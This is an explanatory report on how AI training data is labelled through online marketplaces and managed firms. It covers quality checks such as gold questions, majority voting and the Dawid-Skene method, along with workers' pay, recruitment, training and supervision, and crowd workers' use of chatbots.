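# Data labelling for AI through online marketplaces and managed firms: quality, pay and control

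## What is data labelling, and who organises it?

Data labelling is the human work of sorting, marking, rating or writing the data that developers use to train and test artificial intelligence (AI) systems. For example, software that detects pedestrians learns from pictures in which people have marked the pedestrians, and a chatbot learns how to answer partly from people's ratings of earlier answers. The client, usually an AI developer or a research group, orders the labels in one of two main ways. It can post tasks on a marketplace, a website where self-employed workers choose their tasks with little or no supervision by the site, or it can hire a managed firm, which selects, trains and supervises the workers. Much of the industry now falls between the two.

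### Three examples of the work

The most familiar kind of labelling is drawing around objects in pictures. Muldoon, Cant and colleagues watched staff at Sama, a labelling firm with offices in Kenya and Uganda, put rectangles around objects or, where the client wanted more precision, trace the edges with polygons (*A typology of artificial intelligence data work*, 2024). Software now does much of the tracing. *SAM 3* (2025) describes how Meta built an image model that finds everything in a picture matching a short phrase. To label the training images, one model proposed a phrase, another outlined each object that seemed to match, and a person accepted or rejected the outlines. After a further check for missed objects, people corrected the failures by hand. The first round produced 4.3 million pairs of image and phrase, on which Meta trained the next version of the model. Meta also trained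 other models on the decisions to accept or reject outlines, which roughly doubled the pace of the work and left people with the harder cases. Outlines are also used to test models. In one part of the test set, three people labelled every pair to measure how well humans do the same task.

Some labelling work consists of choosing between two chatbot answers, which often requires no special training. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants saw two answers to a query side by side and marked which they would rather receive, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Records of such choices are called preference data. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the usual way to train a chatbot on this data. Developers first build a separate reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model,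 relates scores to choices. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the chance that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)), so equal scores give a 50% chance and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the choices people made. The developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

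Preference questions have no right answer to look up, and people do not always answer them the same way twice. Ten participants in the memory study judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They made the same choice in 68% of 75 comparisons.

Writing a marking scheme is slower and needs an expert. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, recruited 182 professionals for a test of legal and financial advice. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) describes what the lawyers among them did. Each wrote a question like those clients bring, then 10 to 30 statements that a reader could judge true or false of any answer. Every statement carried a weight between −10 and +10, so an answer might gain points for applying the right rule and lose some for discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code. A second expert reviewed and edited the scheme, and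 a language model used it to mark the answers of 20 chatbots.

Developers also turn marking schemes into rewards for training (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). *JudgmentBench* tests whether these schemes or comparisons between answers better capture expert judgement. The researchers gave 51 practising lawyers AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks, deliberately written at three levels of quality. Lawyers comparing two answers preferred the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time, while marking-scheme scores ranked it higher 54.2% of the time (a tie counted as half). The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for scoring an answer. However, the better answers were also longer, and the researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance in comparisons was associated with length. Marking schemes also show where an answer lost points, while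 a preference comes without a reason. The choice of label therefore matters, and a client has to make it before looking for anyone to produce the labels.

### From order to delivered label

Most orders involve a client, an intermediary and a worker. The client supplies the raw data and the labelling instructions, which are written and illustrated rules for choosing the correct label. The intermediary is the marketplace or firm that brings the work to the worker. Large clients use many intermediaries at once. Silva, in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, counts at least 30 serving five American technology companies.

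A client that uses a marketplace does most of the organising itself. For example, a client might want an outline drawn round every pedestrian in ten thousand street photographs. Under the terms of Toloka (2025), a data company with a self-service site, the client pays money into an account, uploads the photographs, and writes the instructions, quality criteria and deadline. It also sets a rate, for which Toloka suggests a range of hourly prices. The fee is reserved when the client launches the project. When a worker accepts the job, a contract forms between the worker and the client. Toloka is not a party to that contract and calls itself a "neutral host" that does not supervise, control or employ the workers. A language model checks the finished outlines, the client receives them, and the fee falls due. If the outlines meet the stated terms but the client is still dissatisfied, it cannot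 ask the worker to redo them and has to post a new project with better instructions and a new fee.

On some marketplaces, the client checks the work. On Prolific, which researchers use to find study participants, the client approves each submission, rejects it or asks the worker to return it. Returning a submission opens the place to somebody else. Prolific approves the work automatically if the client has not reviewed it after 21 days. Amazon Mechanical Turk, the best-known marketplace until it closed on 30 September 2026, allowed 30 days, according to its *FAQs* (2026). A worker can lose more than one fee through a rejection, because Prolific removes people who collect too many.

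With a managed firm, the client sends the same photographs to a single supplier, which finds the people to label them. *Whose AI Dream?* (Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan, 2022) describes the routine, based on interviews with 25 annotators in India, with managers, and with engineers who buy labels. The firm usually hires its staff through several rounds of interviews, some with trial tasks, and teaches them its tools. For each new project, it trains them for a few days on the client's instructions, though firms in a hurry skip this. Each morning a team lead hands out the day's images, and the annotators work towards a target. A quality analyst checks the results before the day ends, and the annotators see any mistakes the next morning. This review and correction of finished labels by a second person is called quality assurance (QA). A senior analyst then checks a sample, and the project manager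 looks at the work once more before it goes to the client.

Annotators can send questions up the same chain. If a pedestrian reflected in a shop window fits none of the rules, the annotator can ask the team lead, who can ask the client. Muldoon and colleagues found that QA staff at Sama raised such cases directly with clients, and that clients sent back substandard work. This lets the firm fix poor instructions during the project. A marketplace client has to get the instructions right before work starts, or find the fault in the results and pay for another round of labelling.

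### Six types of supplier

Writers on this subject use many overlapping terms, including microwork, crowdwork and ghost work, some of which also cover activities unrelated to AI, such as consumer surveys. Muldoon and colleagues proposed a typology to clear this up. It classifies data work by whether the workers are a self-employed crowd or employees, whether the supplier offers general services or only AI data work, and whether the work happens outside the AI company or within it. This gives six types rather than eight, because the distinction between general and specialised suppliers applies only to outside suppliers.

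| | Self-employed crowd | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Outside supplier, general services | Generalist platform: Microworkers, and formerly Mechanical Turk | Generalist outsourcing firm: TELUS Digital |
| Outside supplier, AI data only | AI data platform: Appen | AI data outsourcing firm: Sama, CloudFactory |
| Within the AI company | Internal data platform: Microsoft's UHRS | Internal data service: annotators on the company's own staff |

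Muldoon and colleagues name no company as an example of the generalist firm or the internal service. TELUS Digital, which is on Silva's list of outsourcing firms, seems to be a generalist firm, since it also runs customer service for other businesses. One manager whom Wang and colleagues interviewed described something close to an internal service. His company had annotators in its own US offices who had stayed for more than three years, while the annotators supplied by a third party kept changing.

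Only Microsoft's employees and authorised partners can post tasks on its internal platform, the Universal Human Relevance System (UHRS), but outside vendors recruit the workers and have them sign confidentiality agreements. Clients value this kind of platform for its secrecy. According to *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026), which still relies on the typology, companies choose between in-house and outside work based on the volume of data, the need for confidentiality and the skills required.

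Muldoon and colleagues present the six as ideal types, simplified models for comparison with real companies. They also list many advantages of specialised firms over platforms, such as closer supervision and better data security. The list warrants some caution, because their most recent fieldwork was at a single specialised firm and a few of the efficiency figures come from the firms' own advertising.

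### Between the marketplace and the firm

Companies do not always fit neatly into one category. Muldoon and colleagues treat Appen as a platform, whereas Silva lists it among the outsourcing firms. Some AI data platforms make workers pass a training course before they can see the harder tasks, which brings these platforms closer to managed firms. Toloka offers clients domain experts, trained generalists or a "global crowd", depending on the job. Its self-service terms allow organisations as well as individuals to take on a project, so a client that posts a task on a marketplace may end up with a firm doing the work.

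Marketplaces and managed firms are better understood as two ends of a range. In the most open marketplaces, anyone may take a task, workers get no training, and the client checks the results. At the managed end, salaried staff work in an office under a team lead who knows them. A supplier moves towards that end when it adds screening, training or review, or takes responsibility for the finished dataset. Toloka says on its sales page that a traditional managed service takes two to four weeks to set up and has a minimum spend of $5,000 or more, while its own site offers an instant start with no minimum. These are a seller's figures for its competitors, but it is plausible that managed services start more slowly and require a higher minimum spend, since recruiting and briefing a team takes time and money.

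The main mixed form is the contractor network, in which a company screens and supervises workers as a firm does but engages them as self-employed contractors, project by project. It has grown with the demand for experts. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that one such company, Mercor, pays around 30,000 lawyers, doctors, cooks and others by the hour. The pricing resembles a consultancy's. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) describes the client paying an hourly rate for the expert and a further charge for coordination, curation and quality assurance. Silva classes Mercor as a crowdwork platform, which fits its contracts with workers better than the service its clients pay for.

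### Workplace, legal status and supervision

Much of the confusion comes from failing to separate where a person works, whether the law counts them as an employee, and who supervises their work. The typology itself combines the first two by contrasting a crowd of scattered contractors with employees on the supplier's premises.

Where people work does not prove whether they are legally employees. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) describes formally independent platform workers who do their tasks at home, in informal premises or in company facilities. Employees also work in different places. Some of the annotators in Wang and colleagues' study worked on the client's premises, and an employee who takes the company laptop home during a lockdown is still an employee. Legal status can also differ from what the contract states. Misclassification means treating a worker as self-employed when the law would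 count that worker as an employee.

Supervision varies independently of workplace and legal status. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) distinguishes outsourcing firms, where human managers direct the work, from platforms, where software does. Platform software may assign tasks, check results and exclude workers with poor records. Toloka disclaims supervision of the people who take its tasks in its terms, but its language model reviews everything they deliver, which a worker could reasonably see as a form of supervision. In a contractor network, someone can work from home, be legally a freelancer and still answer to a project manager.

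The value of these arrangements to clients and workers depends on four things: quality, selection, pay and control. Quality is the accuracy and consistency of the labels, which a client can check far more easily when the label is an outline than when it is a preference. Selection covers who gets to do the work and how the supplier chooses them. Pay is best measured as effective hourly pay, which is earnings divided by all the time a worker spends, including any unpaid searching, testing, training and waiting. Control covers who writes the instructions, who may question them, and who makes the final decision on whether a label is right.

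## How does a marketplace get usable labels from strangers?

Amazon Mechanical Turk offered every task to all its active workers by default, according to its *Selecting eligible workers*. In the marketplace's *Participation Agreement*, Amazon disclaimed responsibility for screening them. Some workers were careful, some misread the instructions, and some clicked at random to collect the fee. Clients therefore limited who could take a task, tested workers along the way and bought several answers to the same question. Marketplaces that are still open use the same methods, though some now do much of the screening themselves.

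### Small tasks and entry filters

The client first divides the work into pieces that a stranger can finish quickly. *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) describes this process for pictures from a car's camera. The client might define a pedestrian as a person with both feet on the ground, and a motorcyclist as a person with both feet on a two-wheeled vehicle. It then turns the definitions into multiple-choice questions, such as whether the object in a picture is a pedestrian, and each task pairs one picture with one question.

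Small tasks let hundreds of people work at once, limit the damage a careless worker can do, and make it cheap to ask several people the same question. Workers typically received a few cents per question, according to *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (Jin, Carman and colleagues, 2018). Clients were mainly paying for workers' time, so Amazon Mechanical Turk advised them to remove slow manual steps from the task page.

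Next, the client decides who may take the task. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *QualificationRequirement* lists the filters that clients could set, including a minimum approval rate (the share of a worker's past submissions that clients had accepted), a minimum number of approved tasks, and a particular location. Clients could also write their own qualification test, or pay extra for "Masters", workers whom Amazon had selected for strong performance over thousands of tasks. Because one rejection would have cut a newcomer's approval rate sharply, the site showed 100% for anyone with fewer than 100 submissions. A client that required only a high approval rate therefore let in complete beginners. To exclude them, it could also require more than 100 approved tasks.

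These minimums were hard on workers, who had to build up a record on whatever tasks they could get. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) estimates that workers spent about 2.25 months of full-time work on poorly paid tasks before they qualified for better-paid ones. It also compares workers' qualifications with the quality of their work on two language tasks, and finds that clients could ease the requirements and still collect good data.

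A high approval rate is also weak evidence of accuracy. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Approving and rejecting work* advised clients to reject work only from people who were clearly making no effort, and the site automatically approved work that nobody reviewed, so a worker could make many honest mistakes and still have a 98% approval rate.

Prolific does more of the screening before any client is involved. According to its *Methodological Justification Pack*, updated in March 2026, Prolific invites 13% of the people on its waiting list to proceed, and 55% of those pass the entry checks, so about 7 in 100 applicants get in. It checks a live video selfie against each applicant's government identity document, and later asks for fresh selfies without warning. Toloka emphasises skill. *Hands-On Tutorial* (Artemova, Tsvigun and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by Toloka staff, recommends matching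 workers to tasks by skill and demographics, then training and testing them before they start.

### Gold questions

Entry filters depend on a worker's past, so clients check current work with gold questions, which are tasks whose correct answers they already know. Jin and colleagues explain that a client can use them as an entry quiz, hide them among ordinary tasks, or do both. When a worker does badly, the marketplace typically throws out all of that person's answers and gives the questions to others, which takes more of the client's time and money.

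Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Review Policy Use Cases* gives a worked example. A client wants to screen photographs for inappropriate content and puts 20 of them in one task, 5 of which are gold questions. The client accepts the worker's answers if at least 4 of the 5 gold answers are right. Otherwise, the site offers the task to another worker, up to three.

Five gold questions, whose answers the client already knows, make only a rough test. If each photograph needs a yes or a no and the pass mark is 80%, somebody guessing at random would pass 19% of the time, while somebody who is right 80% of the time would fail 26% of the time. With 20 gold questions, the guesser would pass less than 1% of the time, but the 80% worker would fail 37% of the time, because that worker's real accuracy is exactly the pass mark. The client also pays workers to answer the gold questions, which made up a quarter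 of the work in Amazon's example.

Opinion surveys have no correct answers to check responses against, so clients on Prolific use attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular option or a nonsensical question that a careful reader would notice. These checks can catch people who are not reading, but they are little help in judging whether an attentive person has understood a difficult labelling rule.

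### Redundancy and majority voting

Even good workers make mistakes, so clients often have several people label the same item, which is called redundancy. The simplest way to combine their answers is a majority vote. If three people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a chance p of being right, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. At p = 0.8 this comes to 0.512 + 0.384, or 89.6%. With five workers it rises to 94.2%.

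| Each worker is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |

Voting helps most when workers are already fairly good. It makes labels worse when workers are wrong more often than right, and Liao and colleagues prove this for any odd number of voters on a yes-or-no question. The gains shrink as more votes are added. For workers who are right 80% of the time, the second and third votes together raise accuracy by 9.6 percentage points, and the fourth and fifth raise it by another 4.6.

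Early results on Mechanical Turk were encouraging. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, gave non-experts five language tasks that experts had already labelled, and found high agreement between the two groups on all five. One task was to rate the emotions in newspaper headlines, and it took an average of four non-experts per headline to match the agreement of a single expert. Those workers had no chatbots to use, and the tasks were short judgements that needed no professional training, so the figure is a poor guide to what a client would need for legal or medical labels.

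A client with a fixed budget must choose between labelling more items and labelling each one more accurately. With money for 300 labels from people who are right 80% of the time, it could label 300 photographs once and expect about 60 errors, or label 100 photographs three times and expect about 10. The larger set may still train the better model. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis found in *Get Another Label?* (2008) that repeat labelling does not always help, but that labelling everything several times can bring a considerable advantage when the unlabelled data itself costs money to obtain or prepare. Repeating labels only for selected items, chosen by how uncertain their labels were, generally worked better still.

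Toloka's staff recommend varying the number of workers per item. Liao and colleagues go further by estimating how likely a given worker is to disagree with the eventual majority on a given picture, and cancelling the assignment before anyone does it if the risk is high. In a simulation using records of more than 200,000 picture-labelling tasks from a professional platform, this removed over 35% of the repeat labels and left more than 99.9% of the majority answers unchanged. However, they compared the results with the original majority vote, so the simulation shows that the client can get the same answers for less money, which is useful only if those answers were right.

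### Giving better workers more weight

A majority vote counts a careful worker and a careless one equally. If the client knows how reliable each worker is, it can get more accurate labels by weighting their votes. For a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely beforehand, the right weight for a worker who is correct with probability p is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A worker who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of about 2.94, and one who is right 70% of the time gets about 0.85.

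Suppose the 95% worker answers "yes" and two 70% workers answer "no". A majority vote gives "no", but the weighted vote gives "yes" by 2.94 to 1.69. The difference of 1.25 converts to a 78% chance that "yes" is correct. It would take four 70% workers to outvote the 95% worker. A worker who guesses at random gets a weight of zero.

Gold questions are one way to estimate these reliabilities. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that can do it without any known answers, by using how workers agree and disagree across many items. It works as follows:

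1. Make a first estimate of the correct answer to every item, usually from the majority vote.
2. Treat those estimates as if they were true, and work out each worker's error rates. For each possible correct answer, this means counting how often the worker gave that answer and how often the worker gave each of the others. Also work out how common each correct answer is overall.
3. Estimate the answers again using those rates. For each possible answer to an item, multiply its overall frequency by the chance that each worker would have responded as they did if it were correct. Divide by the total over all possible answers to get a probability.
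4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

Someone who often disagrees with otherwise reliable people has less influence in the next round. This changes the estimated answers, which then change everyone's estimated error rates. The procedure is an example of expectation-maximisation. It settles on estimates that no small adjustment would improve, though a different starting point might have led to better ones.

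The error rates in step 2 capture how reliable each of a worker's possible answers is, as well as their overall accuracy. For example, a worker might answer "pedestrian" for 95% of the photographs that contain one, but also for 40% of those that do not. Their "pedestrian" is weak evidence because they are only about 2.4 times as likely to give that answer when there is a pedestrian as when there is none. Their "no pedestrian" deserves much more weight because they are 12 times as likely to give it when there is none.

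That detail requires a lot of data. With five possible labels, each worker has a table of 25 error rates, and a worker who has labelled only a few items does not provide enough answers to fill it in reliably. Jin and colleagues identify this as the method's main weakness. Later versions pool information from similar workers or add the results of gold questions. A simpler version, the one-coin model, gives each worker a single accuracy figure, like a coin that comes up "right" a fixed share of the time. Toloka maintains a free software toolkit, Crowd-Kit, that includes these methods, so clients do not have to program them.

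### When workers make the same mistake

All these calculations assume that workers' mistakes are independent given the correct answer, and unclear instructions break that assumption. Under the definitions that Liao and colleagues use as an example, someone riding a kick scooter, with one foot on the ground and the other on the board, is neither a pedestrian nor a motorcyclist. If most workers label this person a pedestrian and the client meant otherwise, asking additional workers will only make the wrong answer look more certain.

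Suppose every worker labels the clear 80% of pictures correctly and misreads the other 20% in the same way. Each worker is right 80% of the time, as in the earlier calculation, but the majority is also right only 80% of the time, however many workers vote. Dawid and Skene's method does no better, because it gives workers who all agree near-perfect scores. It would give a lower score to the one worker who had understood the client correctly.

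In practice, errors fall somewhere between these extremes. Liao and colleagues found that the main predictors of disagreement with the majority included ambiguous images, differences between workers and tiredness during a shift. A client can use disagreement to find doubtful labels, but a misreading that every worker shares produces none. Gold questions will expose a shared misreading only if the client thought to include the awkward cases, which it could then have covered in the instructions.

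Majority voting doesn't work for some tasks, such as summarising an article, because two people will write different sentences and both summaries may be good. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *HIT Review Policies* describes an automatic comparison that treated even a difference in capital letters as a mismatch. The client can ask other workers to rate the summaries, but then has to check the ratings too. Majority voting can be used for preference data, but the result is the majority's taste, and weighting workers by how often they agree with the majority would penalise unusual preferences as if they were errors.

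### Approving or refusing payment

After checking the work, the client pays for it or refuses to. Mechanical Turk let clients automate this decision. In the photograph example, the client could have the site approve anyone who got at least four of the five gold questions right. The client could also have it approve answers that matched the majority, but then a worker who was right might not be paid when the majority was wrong.

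The contract required "good cause" for a rejection, and under Amazon's guidance it was inappropriate to penalise workers for mistakes caused by unclear instructions. But Amazon did not take responsibility for resolving disputes, so in practice the client decided. A client could reverse a rejection within 30 days if it found that the worker was not at fault.

Prolific gives clients less freedom to refuse payment than Mechanical Turk does. Its *Who should I reject?* allows them to refuse when someone fails the attention checks, skips essential questions or makes very little effort. One failed check is enough in a study of under five minutes, while longer studies require more than one. A client may not refuse payment because someone's accuracy fell below a threshold the client set. It can leave those answers out of its data, but it still has to pay for them. Gold questions on Prolific are therefore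 mainly a way to filter data, whereas clients on Mechanical Turk could also use them to decide who got paid.

Clients can reject a submission for speed only if the worker finished more than three standard deviations faster than average. In many studies that is impossible. For example, if the average time is ten minutes and the standard deviation is four, the cutoff is minus two minutes. Prolific can overturn invalid rejections, and it reports that clients rejected 0.5% of submissions in 2025. It attributes the low figure to earlier screening, but the narrow grounds for rejection probably also contribute.

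### A careful process against GPT-4

By 2023, several studies had found that OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled text better than Mechanical Turk workers did. Many of these studies omitted normal precautions, such as removing weak workers or combining answers properly. He, Huang and colleagues (2024) therefore took such precautions throughout the process in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*. They split the abstracts of 200 biomedical papers into 3,177 pieces and asked workers to label each as background, purpose, method, finding or other.

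Workers needed a US location, a 98% approval rate and at least 3,000 approved tasks, and had to pass a paid test with a tutorial video. The researchers divided those who passed between two versions of the task page, a basic one and one that colour-coded the labels and prevented hasty submissions. Twenty people labelled every piece of text on each version. The researchers released the work in four batches. After each batch, they paid everybody, checked a sample of ten abstracts and barred the weakest workers from later ones. A biomedical expert's labels served as the correct answers.

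Despite the filters, most individual workers were right only 20–30% of the time, while random guessing among the five labels would give 20%. A majority vote was right 47.7% of the time on the basic page and 44.2% on the advanced one. The best result from workers' labels, 81.5%, came from the advanced page, after the researchers discarded all answers from the workers they had barred and combined the rest using the one-coin Dawid-Skene method. GPT-4 scored 83.6%.

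Neither step was enough by itself. On the advanced page, discarding the barred workers' answers raised the majority vote only to 49.0%, and the one-coin method reached only 51.7% on everyone's answers. The full version of Dawid and Skene's method reached only 63.7% after the same clean-up, possibly because it had too many error rates to estimate. The 81.5% was the best result from 48 combinations of page, clean-up rule and voting method. The researchers could identify it because they had an expert's labels for everything, which an ordinary client would lack.

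The crowd was still useful as an addition to the model. When the researchers treated GPT-4 as one more worker on the advanced page, two of the eight voting methods beat the model alone, with accuracies of 87.5% and 87.0%. The crowd was better at recognising findings, and GPT-4 was better at the other four labels. But forty workers cost $16.94 per abstract including Amazon's fee, while ten runs of GPT-4 cost $0.61. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, so a client with a similar task would now have even less reason to start with a crowd.

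### Workers who use AI

Many workers have used chatbots to do their tasks, although Mechanical Turk's contract barred workers from substituting automated methods for their own judgement. For the study *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers a dollar each in June 2023 to summarise medical abstracts, a job that is slow for people and easy for a chatbot. They trained a detector on summaries by people and by ChatGPT, recorded what workers typed and pasted, and estimated that 33–46% of workers had used AI.

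The sample was small, with 46 summaries from 44 workers. The lower estimate counts 15 summaries as AI-written and has a 95% confidence interval of 20–45%, while the higher one counts 21 and has an interval of 31–61%. The pasting records give the estimates some support. The detector's stricter setting classed all five summaries typed without pasting as human. Of the 13 that involved pasting but shared little text with the original abstract, it classed 10 as AI-written.

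By 2025, AI use by workers was a much bigger problem on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on both sites in July and August that year, requiring an approval rate above 98%. They flagged participants who said they had used AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it, which came to 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk group also came from closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together or were the same person. The flags don't prove AI use, but the gap is far too large to be explained by a few false alarms. The results also confirm that clients can learn little from an approval rate.

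AI use weakens redundancy as well as individual answers. Xu and Malkin found that the flagged answers to an open question were more alike in meaning than the others, with an average similarity score of 0.54 against 0.35. If three workers paste a question into the same chatbot, the client may pay for three answers and get little more information than one would provide. Dawid and Skene's method could then rate those workers as highly reliable because they agree.

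Clients struggle to tell which workers are using AI to write their answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026 for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowds, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. The signs they mentioned most often were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work. Speed is a doubtful clue, because suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's surveys took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. Even so, 17 of the 44 researchers had rejected submissions they believed came from AI.

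Preventing AI use can be much harder on one marketplace than on another. When Xu and Malkin asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they flagged nobody. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting but still suspected at least 27.5% of participants of using AI, and 29.4% now gave useless replies, such as "yes" to a question that needed a sentence. Many of these workers were apparently unwilling to do the task themselves.

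Prolific estimates from its own audits that AI-assisted answering among its participants is below 1%, well under Xu and Malkin's 8%, although their figure represents only four people. Prolific also offers clients an automatic check for AI-written answers, which in its tests caught 78.9% of them and wrongly flagged 0.6% of genuine ones. It reports that 98.7% of flags were correct, but that share depends on how common AI use is. If 100 of 10,000 answers involved AI, the check would correctly flag about 79 and wrongly flag about 59, so more than two in five flagged answers would be genuine. A failed check can be grounds for refusing payment, so it is important that clients follow Prolific's advice to read the answer and consider the worker's explanation first.

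Fully automated respondents are a separate problem, and the evidence on them is mixed. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports an "alarming rate" of apparently bot-generated answers in a Prolific study that had no protection against bots. Prolific cites a 2026 preprint by Kay and Vlasceanu that flagged almost no Prolific participants as synthetic, compared with about 9% at the survey company Qualtrics. Xu and Malkin found no AI agents operating the browser in their surveys, but they collected their data before such tools were widely available. When they tested several agents, the agents often identified themselves as AI and declined to answer surveys meant for people, though a worker determined to cheat would presumably look for an agent that did not.

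Most of this evidence concerns written answers, where pasted text leaves a trace, but much labelling consists of choosing one of a few options. Xu and Malkin could not tell whether the people they flagged had also used AI for the multiple-choice questions or had clicked without reading.

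## How does a managed firm select, train and supervise a labelling team?

A marketplace client often cannot tell whether a worker misread the instructions, hurried or used a chatbot. A managed firm can find out more easily, because the same people work on a project for weeks or months under a lead who sees their mistakes. Two field studies describe in detail how managed firms select, train and supervise their teams.

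Muldoon, Cant and colleagues visited three Sama offices, two in Nairobi and one in the Ugandan city of Gulu, in April and May 2023. They watched the production floor and held 46 interviews with workers and managers. They explain in *The poverty of ethical AI* (2023) that Sama volunteered for the study, invited most of the interviewees and provided the rooms, though they also found some current and former workers without its help. The interviews are so more likely to understate problems than exaggerate them.

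Wang and colleagues covered more firms in less depth. They interviewed people by video between December 2020 and July 2021, when the pandemic ruled out visits. Most of their 25 annotators labelled images for self-driving cars. Neither study measured whether a particular way of selecting or training people improved the labels.

### The pilot batch

Before the main work starts, the client can send the firm a small pilot batch to test the instructions. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020) recommends this, based on a workshop of more than 30 experienced project managers at Bloomberg, a financial information company. Several testers label the same items independently. Where their answers conflict, the project manager asks each tester how they understood the instructions. If one tester included a pedestrian's umbrella in the outline and another left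 it out, the instructions need a rule about umbrellas. One person should write and update the instructions to keep them consistent, and the pilot should have a fixed length so that it does not delay the project.

Some clients also consider several suppliers before choosing. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) recruited candidate teams of professional annotators to decide whether the work of AI agents met specific criteria, four for research reports and five for programming tasks. It then reviewed the pilot errors with the selected teams and clarified the guideline where the same kind of unclear case kept coming up.

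### Recruitment

Sama recruits people from poor backgrounds as part of its stated social mission. In 2023, applicants who met its criteria, such as low previous earnings or a lack of formal work, could take AI101, a ten-day course that ran for five hours a day and covered digital literacy, preparation for office work and the basics of labelling. Sama paid them $5 a day towards transport and meals. Senior managers told Muldoon and colleagues that at any time the company might have 40,000 applicants, 2,000 people who had finished the course, and 1,000 former project workers waiting for another assignment. This let Sama staff a large project quickly, but the people waiting "on the bench" received no pay.

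Indian firms usually required a degree. All 25 annotators in Wang and colleagues' study had one in engineering or technology, and managers in Nepal, Kenya and the Philippines described similar requirements. One manager said a degree was a quick way to screen for literacy and computer skills. Many interviews also included a programming test, although none of the annotators had needed to program on the job. Labelling experience was optional and could count against an applicant, because experienced annotators expected higher pay.

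Sama showed signs of the same preference despite its mission. Almost everyone the researchers interviewed in Gulu had a bachelor's degree, and a manager said that graduates picked up the concepts faster. These firms were mainly selecting people who would be easy to train. A degree is weak evidence of whether someone will still notice a half-hidden cyclist at the end of a ten-hour day, so the firm has to assess that during training and production.

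### Training and skill records

New annotators at the Indian firms typically had two weeks of general training, though two of the companies gave three or four weeks. Some firms gave presentations, while others relied on videos or left trainees to read brochures. The trainees then practised on a demonstration dataset. The training materials were often out of date because the tools and techniques changed quickly. Several annotators thought detailed instructions for the actual project were more useful.

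The shorter training before each project was also a chance to learn from colleagues. One annotator had found that he made fewer mistakes if he looked through a whole folder of images before labelling any of them, then worked across each image in one direction. The general training had left out the keyboard shortcuts in the company's software, so another annotator spent two weeks finding them, and they made him much faster. When a firm skipped project training to meet a deadline, newcomers sat beside an experienced annotator and watched. Wang and colleagues thought that skipping the training did more harm than good, which seems right for a project with unusual rules, though they had no error rates to test it.

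Sama recorded the projects each worker had completed and classified skills by how long people took to become proficient. Labelling street scenes, household objects that a robot vacuum cleaner might encounter, and LiDAR (three-dimensional laser scans) were separate skills, with LiDAR among the hardest. When a client ordered a large LiDAR project, Sama could look up which workers already had that skill.

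Such a record is useful only if people stay. Managers told Wang and colleagues that annotators typically stayed for 12–18 months, whereas Muldoon and colleagues report that a large share of Sama's workers had worked there for at least three to five years. However, most of the Sama workers in the study were on contracts of one or three months. Many stayed because they had few other options, and the company could keep their skills without promising them steady work. After the researchers presented their findings, Sama extended its standard contract to 12 months.

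### Small teams and daily targets

In the Indian firms, one quality analyst typically checked the work of four or five annotators. The team lead set a daily target. Often, the lead gave a sample of the new data to a fast, an average and a slow annotator and averaged the number of items they finished in a set time. Another method was to average a whole team's results. Either way, some annotators would struggle to reach the target from the start. Firms commonly raised it once most of the team could meet it.

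One annotator's target rose in steps from 30 images a day to 65, while the analysts' target was 250. In a nine-hour day, those targets would leave the annotator about eight minutes to label each image and an analyst about two minutes to check it. Corrections to the previous day's work did not count towards the target. Some firms set the same target for drawing boxes as for semantic segmentation, in which the annotator assigns every part of an image to a category such as road, tree or pavement. Segmentation is harder, so the annotators doing it have a reason to rush, and the analysts are left to catch their mistakes.

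Sama's managers assessed attendance, time spent working and accuracy, and in 2023 they also used software to monitor workers' screens. A worker who kept missing targets could be put on a performance improvement plan and lose their job within six weeks. Some workers put in unpaid hours to catch up, so the firm's apparent productivity partly depended on hours it did not count.

### Quality checks and contract measures

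Tseng and colleagues advise project managers to set targets for quality, productivity and timeliness. These are usually an accuracy rate, a number of items per day or week, and a delivery date. Muldoon and colleagues found that every project at Sama had to aim for at least 95% accuracy, and that some clients, especially those developing self-driving vehicles, required 98–99%. The Indian firms usually reached about 98% after three rounds of checks, though some told their annotators to make no errors.

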